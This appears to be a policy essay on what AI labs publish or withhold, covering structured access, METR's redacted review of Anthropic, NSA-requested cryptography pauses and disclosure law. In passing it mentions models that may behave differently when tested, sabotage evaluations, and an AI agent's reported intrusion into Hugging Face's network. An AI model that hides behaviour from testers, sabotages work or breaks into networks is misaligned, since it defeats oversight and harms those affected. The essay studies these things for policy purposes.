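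Even a fair program for outsiders would leave the labs' own staff ahead. Hammersley (2026) observed in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that the best models, and the computers to run them, are often available only to researchers inside the companies. A mathematician at Anthropic can try a problem on a model that a mathematician at a university may not be able to use for months, if ever.

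Structured access also makes theft easier to contain. If a criminal steals a trusted customer's password, the lab can close the account, but it can do nothing about a stolen copy of the weights. Structured access does not prevent distillation, however.

### Details for approved readers

Other scientists sometimes need to see a paper's sensitive data or code to check the work. A Microsoft-led team faced this problem with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025).

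Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. A research team tested whether AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that it no longer resembled anything on those lists but would probably still work. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The team told the programs' makers before publishing and helped them write a patch. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

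Anyone who wants to verify that figure, or build a better screener, needs the variants and the code that produced them. A poisoner would want the same files, especially the 3% of variants that still get through. The team therefore published the paper but gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit based in Geneva. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS groups the material by how dangerous it is, so someone can receive the less sensitive data without the full software. The team also funded the system's continued operation and planned for material to be made public once it is no longer dangerous, and for another body to take over if IBBIS closes.

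The main advantage of this arrangement is that the authors don't choose their own critics. A lab that holds the files itself can turn down a rival, or a scientist with a record of finding its mistakes, and give caution as the reason. IBBIS has less reason to turn such people down. It can still be too slow or too strict, and approved readers can leak what they receive, so the arrangement best suits a small group with an obvious need, such as people who build screening software. It would be much harder to run for a popular language model with a hundred thousand interested researchers.

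AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code or weights. The paper contained *pseudocode*, an outline of the program that a computer can't run. Researchers could use the model through a free website, but only for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a small selection of drug-like molecules.

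*Nature* normally expects authors to make such code available, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, said he had asked for the code and never received it. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use in six months. In November 2024 it published the code and began offering the weights, for noncommercial work only, to academics who applied.

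DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, and *Nature*'s editor mentioned biosecurity in defending the decision. But Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind also said the company had to avoid harming Isomorphic's commercial drug discovery. The restrictions closely match that commercial motive, because a ban on commercial use does little to stop a terrorist and a limit on drug-like molecules mostly hinders people who design drugs.

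Both projects ended up sharing withheld material with approved readers. Before their paper appeared, Wittmann and colleagues settled what to withhold, why, and how readers could apply for it. With AlphaFold 3, outsiders had no way to get the code until they protested, and DeepMind itself decides who receives the weights. The six-month delay was also less effective than it might have been, because other groups used the time to build their own versions. Boltz-1, the fully open model from MIT, came out within days of DeepMind's release.

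### Evaluators inside the lab

A lab may also withhold some information even from vetted researchers, such as test scores for unreleased models or the amount of computing it uses. It can let a few evaluators examine this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for doing so. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive.

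The most ambitious attempt at an outside check so far is a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a lab whose models help build their successors could soon move faster than anyone can supervise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

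METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could accelerate other AI developers.

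Readers can still follow part of METR's argument that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Anthropic keeps an index that combines many tests into one score, and METR found that the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these numbers alone, a careful reader could believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR settled on a figure around two partly because of evidence it could not publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

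METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it kept control of its methods. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, partly in a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the redacted evidence, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

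That judgment gave outsiders information they could not have found in Anthropic's public risk report. The public report, published in August, put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

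METR could also discount weak evidence that staff might have taken more seriously. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times faster. METR gave this very little weight, since someone who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

It is hard to say whether the redactions were justified. As with the capabilities research that Anthropic doesn't publish, the stated reason is equally consistent with a concern for safety and a concern for profit. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, but evaluators can also assess whether redactions are justified. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it, it read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed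 with the reasons for them. Readers would learn much more from an assessment like that of each major redaction than from knowing only that something is missing. Anthropic could also set dates for releasing the redacted material, much as IBBIS can make files public later, because a training metric that would help a competitor today may be of little use in two years.

On 27 November the British House of Commons committee that covers business and technology wrote to Anthropic asking to see the redacted parts of the report. Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report or the omitted information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

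The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might have good grounds for keeping the material from the public, but argued that it could still show the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because Anthropic's concern is that other developers will learn from the material, and the committee doesn't train models. There is still a risk of a leak, which grows with every reader.

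Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

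### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for a good deal of control (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

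The sources said the labs worried most that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. The worry has some basis, since an evaluator who spent the autumn at one lab and the winter at another would know things that each lab would very much like to learn about the other. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The ban seems reasonable, but the monitoring would make it awkward for an employee to tell an evaluator anything the company would rather keep quiet.

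No contract can fully settle the matter, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. If an evaluator found that the bug-finding model became much more likely to deceive people after a particular stage of training, both the public and competitors would want to know which stage.

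In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may disclose large cuts. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

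Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, at least for new firms. Even METR, which Anthropic knew well, could not decide for itself whether to publish most of the best evidence. OpenAI's partners arguably had more freedom in 2019, because OpenAI could block their papers on GPT-2 only on safety grounds. Seven years later, a lab can also object that a finding would help its rivals, an objection that applies to far more findings.

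The labs also decide who evaluates them. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that a month earlier the company had declined to submit its latest model for testing at a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but an evaluator that depends on an invitation has to consider whether it will be invited again, even if it takes no money from the lab and holds no shares in it.

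### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can check a mathematical result without being invited to. On the day of the 2026 World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. He posted the result on social media without a paper, and Hammersley recounts that other mathematicians confirmed it within a day.

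They could do so because the whole argument fits in a few lines. The conjecture concerns rules, built from polynomials, that turn each point in space into another point. At every point one can compute the rule's *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks space nearby. The conjecture implied that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the rule never sends two different points to the same place. Alpöge's rule turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a point with these three coordinates:

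- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet anyone can confirm by hand that it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The check is the same whether a person, a public model or a secret model found the formula.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can confirm each step follows from the ones before.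 A reader who trusts that program needs to check only that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one the manuscript claims to prove. That check can be subtle, because a slightly wrong definition may turn a hard theorem into an easy one, but it is far less work than checking the proof.

The other 55%, or about 400 manuscripts, need human readers. OpenAI could produce them much faster than mathematicians can check them, so publishing everything at once shifted a lot of work to people outside the company.

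Even a perfect proof supports only its theorem, not claims about how often the model fails or how much help it had. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone who had seen only the 722 manuscripts might have guessed a much higher rate. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for the number of attempts and the prompts, as they do for any other claim about a model they can't use.

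The evidence that a model is safe consists of tests that someone ran on it, and readers without access can't repeat them. Giving everyone the model would help, but they still couldn't check its safety the way they can check a proof. A finite proof can establish a theorem about all numbers, but testers can try only some of the situations a model will meet, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not try to escape human control" as an exact statement, either, so a program like Lean couldn't check it against billions of weights.

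The field also lacks agreed methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, and that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. When a model does well on a test of good behavior, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment whose readers had to rely on opaque judgment.

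Evidence that a model is unsafe can be easier to check than evidence that it is safe. If the bug-finding model breaks into a company's network during a test, the company can use its own records to work out what happened. Hugging Face did this after the intrusion by OpenAI's agent in July 2026, and published a detailed technical timeline without needing OpenAI's weights. One confirmed break-in refutes a claim that the model never attacks outsiders, but a year without one doesn't prove the claim.

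## When have governments decided what labs may publish?

Labs usually decide for themselves what to publish, but in 2026 the US government took part in one of their most important decisions, which concerned encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The methods in common use depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, but by that summer AI models were making progress on some of them.

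### The encryption findings of 2026

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately disclosed this progress to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei named no sources and wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

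In a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused research on breaking codes at the NSA's request. Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), The Information reported OpenAI's pause, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had requested the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters added Google. The similar reports from several outlets make the account more credible, though the outlets may have relied on some of the same sources.

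The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA urged organizations to switch faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in current use, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the NSA's call the same day. The NSA and two other government offices added that there was not yet an "immediate and widespread threat".

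Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The statement did not mention a pause.

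On 8 December the NSA responded to the reports by saying that it was not slowing AI. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, described this as pushing back on the claim that the agency had requested a pause. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency could ask three labs to stop one kind of work and still truthfully deny slowing AI in general.

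| Claim | Who supports it | Status on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Labs found weaknesses and told the government | OpenAI, Anthropic and the NSA | Confirmed |
| Labs consulted the government on what to disclose | OpenAI and Anthropic | Confirmed by the companies |
| The government asked labs to pause research | Anonymous sources | The NSA has not given a direct answer |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Anonymous sources | Unconfirmed |
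| The NSA is considering lasting restrictions | Anonymous sources | Unconfirmed |

### What the labs published that autumn

The same labs published other results that bear on encryption, some of them during the reported pause. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each released a faster method for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, which refuted a long-held belief about how hard such problems must be. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The result concerned how the work grows as problems get very large, so it did not give anyone a practical way to read encrypted messages.

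In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA, a widely used form of encryption, when it uses 1,024-bit keys. Under security standards set years earlier, organizations were already supposed to stop using keys that short. The announcement mostly gave those still using them another reason to switch quickly, and a better option was already available.

On 30 November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The publication date is consistent with reports that Anthropic had been on hold since October, because the research could have been finished before the hold began.

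The withheld findings differ from these because they affect systems that people still rely on. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards, or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. People speculated online, some fearing that banks were days from disaster, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*, reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, did point to the two main methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, but said he could not yet give all the details.

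Secrecy was probably only part of the reason for the alarm that week. Experts quickly judged how serious the published finding was, and nobody could do the same for the secret one, but the secret finding was probably also more serious. Publishing its full method might have calmed the experts while also helping attackers.

How much a delay helps depends on what the encryption protects. Attackers can record encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting it. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data is in danger whenever *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years an organization needs to upgrade, and *z* is how many years it will take someone to break the old encryption. Officials in the United States and elsewhere hope to finish upgrading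 by 2031. A hospital that upgrades in 2031 and must keep records private for 20 years needs its old encryption to remain unbroken until 2051. Keeping an attack secret for six months barely helps that hospital. It helps a bank more, because the bank mainly worries about forged payments, and that danger mostly ends when the bank upgrades.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other organizations could also have started sooner if they had received the warning in the summer. A government can keep a method secret and still publish a warning, although rivals would learn from the warning that there is something to find. Cottier estimates that news of GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, which suggests that such a hint can be valuable.

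### The rules under discussion

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was considering three lasting restrictions. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

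Democracy Now!'s later *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) was less careful. It described the proposals as a directive that the NSA had already given, and added that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. It also called the agency's legal authority unclear, which fits what is known. Reuters noted that the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, and that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

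OpenAI and Anthropic have already adopted something like the second restriction. They said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A government that controls what models do for users can prevent a paper from being written, which attracts less attention than banning the paper. An academic who relies on a hosted model may see only that it refuses to help.

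The clearance rule would be hardest on foreign researchers. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose permission to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or give the work to Americans.

An older and milder precedent dates from the late 1970s, when academic cryptographers began publishing work that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The arrangement was public, and researchers could refuse the NSA's requests for changes and publish anyway. If the recent reports are right, the labs' pause was secret until journalists revealed it, and outsiders had no way of knowing whether a lab could safely refuse.

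The NSA has also been gaining influence over model releases more generally. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes an executive order under which federal agencies use a classified process to test advanced models' hacking abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models". The testing is officially voluntary, but VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" without announcing it, though he did not name them. If he is right, developers may find it hard to treat the tests as optional.

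### Export controls on weights

The government has also tried to restrict weights through a public rule. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned chips but also covered some model weights. American companies would have needed a license to send most countries the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

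The license requirement did not apply to weights that a developer had published, partly because export controls generally exempt published information and partly because officials thought the open models of the time did more good than harm. The exemption looks backwards as a security measure, since a company would have needed a license to send its best model to one customer in India, but not to post the same weights on the internet for everyone.

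The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. The exemption makes sense if the purpose was to protect a lead, because there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. If the rule had survived, foreign developers could have narrowed its scope. For example, a strong open release from China could have freed some American models from control.

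The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Critics had complained about paperwork and the treatment of friendly countries, and most of the argument was over chips. The episode gives little evidence about whether controls on weights work, because companies never had to follow them.

Later proposals targeted weights entering the country. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China, which could have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's models. Restrictions that officials considered in July 2026 led to the open letter from NVIDIA and others. Such a ban would restrict what Americans may use but not what a Chinese lab may publish, which is why Amodei doubted that it would stop criminals or hostile governments.

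Banning Chinese models from government computers is a much narrower measure because it doesn't restrict what anyone outside government may read or run. An agency, like a company, can reasonably refuse software it does not trust.

### Does free speech cover model weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which means blocking speech before it appears rather than punishing it afterwards. A paper that describes a training procedure is clearly speech, but it is much harder to say whether weights are.

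The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the U.S. government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued over the requirement to get a license first. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court ruled for him 2–1, calling the requirement an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the case ended without a final ruling on whether the requirement was constitutional.

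In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did.

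Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code. A programmer can learn from reading source code, but nobody can follow a developer's thinking by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. The government would argue that publishing weights is more like handing over a machine. A lab would reply that researchers learn from weights by running experiments on them, and that they publish models to contribute to a scientific discussion. Both descriptions are accurate, and a court might well protect weights while allowing narrow restrictions based on a demonstrated danger.

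A paper has stronger protection, but it is not absolute. In 1979 a judge decided that the possible harm was great enough to bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later because other people knew the same things and a newspaper had printed similar material.

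The NSA's reported proposals might avoid this problem. People who receive security clearances agree to let the government review what they later publish about classified matters. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. If labs could employ only cleared researchers for certain work, the government would not need to ban papers, because those researchers would already have agreed to seek permission before publishing.

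An informal request also leaves little to challenge in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. Officials may still ask, and a company may agree. A lab that wants a good relationship with the government has little reason to sue, and an outside researcher can't sue over a request they never hear about.

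### What Europe and California require labs to disclose

Governments can also require labs to publish. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both do this, but neither requires a lab to release its code, full training procedure or weights.

The EU requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. An outsider could learn from this that a lab had used a particular newspaper, but could not search the data itself for test questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo's training data.

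Companies must also keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and computing power, which are almost exactly the details that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the regulator can see details that the public can't.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

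SB 53 focuses more on safety. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report dangerous incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain those reports through an ordinary records request.

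| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary of training data | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Authorities only | Technical documentation on request, serious incidents | Serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Trade secrets | The public summary can be general, and officials must protect confidential documents | Developers can redact, but must describe and justify the cuts |
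| Open-weight models | Exempt from some documentation if the license is free enough and there is no systemic risk | No special exemption |

California has a useful rule on redactions. A developer can remove trade secrets, or material that would endanger public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows. METR gave readers much the same help by listing what Anthropic had cut from its report. A developer can still describe a cut vaguely, and someone has to be willing to challenge the description.

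To qualify for the EU's exemption for open models, developers must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's license requires this of larger companies that sell access to hosted models, so K3 would probably not qualify. Olmo 3 fits the criteria much better. Even developers of fully open models must publish a summary of the training data, because open weights do not show what data the model was trained on.

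Both laws use computing power to identify the most important models, which works poorly for some models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and that Kimi K2.5 is below both. Distillation makes the problem worse because a developer can copy some of a stronger model's ability without using enough computing power to bring its own model under the rules.

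SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

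Forced disclosure also raises a free-speech question, because the American right to speak includes some right to stay silent. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report test results or a break-in is probably less open to legal challenge, since it asks for facts about a product rather than opinions on a political controversy. A duty to explain which risks a company considers catastrophic would be harder to defend than that.

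### Should the government have a say?

The best reason to involve the government in a case like encryption is that a lab lacks the information to decide alone. It does not know which military systems still use an old cipher, or whether a foreign intelligence service has already found the same weakness. If one has, keeping the weakness secret protects very little, and the warning is urgent. The NSA may know the answer. The day after the joint statement, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area.

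Government involvement can also reduce how much a lab loses by holding back. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. When the government asks all the leading American labs to pause, it treats them alike, but foreign labs can continue. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The 90-day estimate is for the models' general capabilities, however, and the gap in code-breaking could be larger or smaller.

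Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Over a period of years, he is surely right. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But a few months of secrecy can help if defenders use that time to upgrade. The objection is stronger against pausing the research than against withholding its results, because a lab that stops looking for weaknesses cannot warn anyone about the next one, and a foreign lab that finds it may not want to.

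The NSA is also an awkward choice of judge, because it wants American systems to be secure and foreign ones to be readable, and both often use the same encryption. Seeing every new weakness first would help it with either goal. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gave two historical reasons for distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed NSA efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence on an official standard for generating keys. The standards agency withdrew the method. Both cases are good reasons not to let the NSA decide alone, although neither involved stopping researchers from publishing.

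Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk". The episode shows how many ways the government can help or hurt a lab, which may make its requests difficult to refuse. It does not show that anyone traded approval for cooperation. If the administration has secretly rejected some models, competitors can't tell whether it judged every model by the same standard.

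Secret requests also make it harder for outsiders to tell why a lab has published nothing new on a subject. The lab may be worried about misuse, a race, its profits or its reputation, or the government may have asked it to stop and the lab may not be free to say so.

VandeHei compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and still judged it "smart, proactive thinking". That may be fair for the encryption findings, since the government eventually warned the public and a replacement already existed. Keeping the rules themselves secret is harder to defend. The administration could publish what kinds of result it wants to see first, how long it may hold them, and who hears an appeal, without revealing anything about a particular weakness. The 1981 study group proposed an advisory committee for disputes between the NSA and cryptographers when the agency had even less experience of working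 with outsiders.

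## Which default fits which artifact?

Thorough review takes up the time of scarce experts, so a lab can't check everything it produces. The default determines whether unreviewed work is published. Reviewers also get some cases wrong. If a lab could review everything without mistakes, it would publish the same work under either default.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a lab finishes 100 pieces of research in a year, and publishing 5 of them would do harm, but nobody knows in advance which 5.

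Under default publication, the lab quickly screens everything. The screen catches 60% of the harmful work and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless work, so the lab publishes 2 harmful results and about 90 harmless ones.

Under default withholding, the lab publishes nothing without a thorough review, and it has time for only 30 reviews a year. It picks the 30 results at random, so on average they include 1.5 harmful results and 28.5 harmless ones. The reviewers catch 90% of the harmful work and wrongly stop 5% of the harmless work. The lab therefore publishes 0.15 harmful results a year, or about one every seven years, and about 27 harmless ones a year.

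Withholding therefore prevents 1.85 harmful publications and loses about 63 harmless ones. It is the better rule only if one harmful publication costs more than about 34 harmless ones bring (63.2 ÷ 1.85). That figure depends heavily on how much of the lab's work is harmful:

| Harmful results in 100 | Harmful publications prevented | Harmless publications lost | Harmless publications lost per harmful one prevented |
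|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 66 | 178 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 63 | 34 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 53 | 7 |

A team that maps crops from satellite images probably belongs in the top row or well above it, and a team that builds hacking tools may belong in the bottom row. A single default would fit at least one of them poorly.

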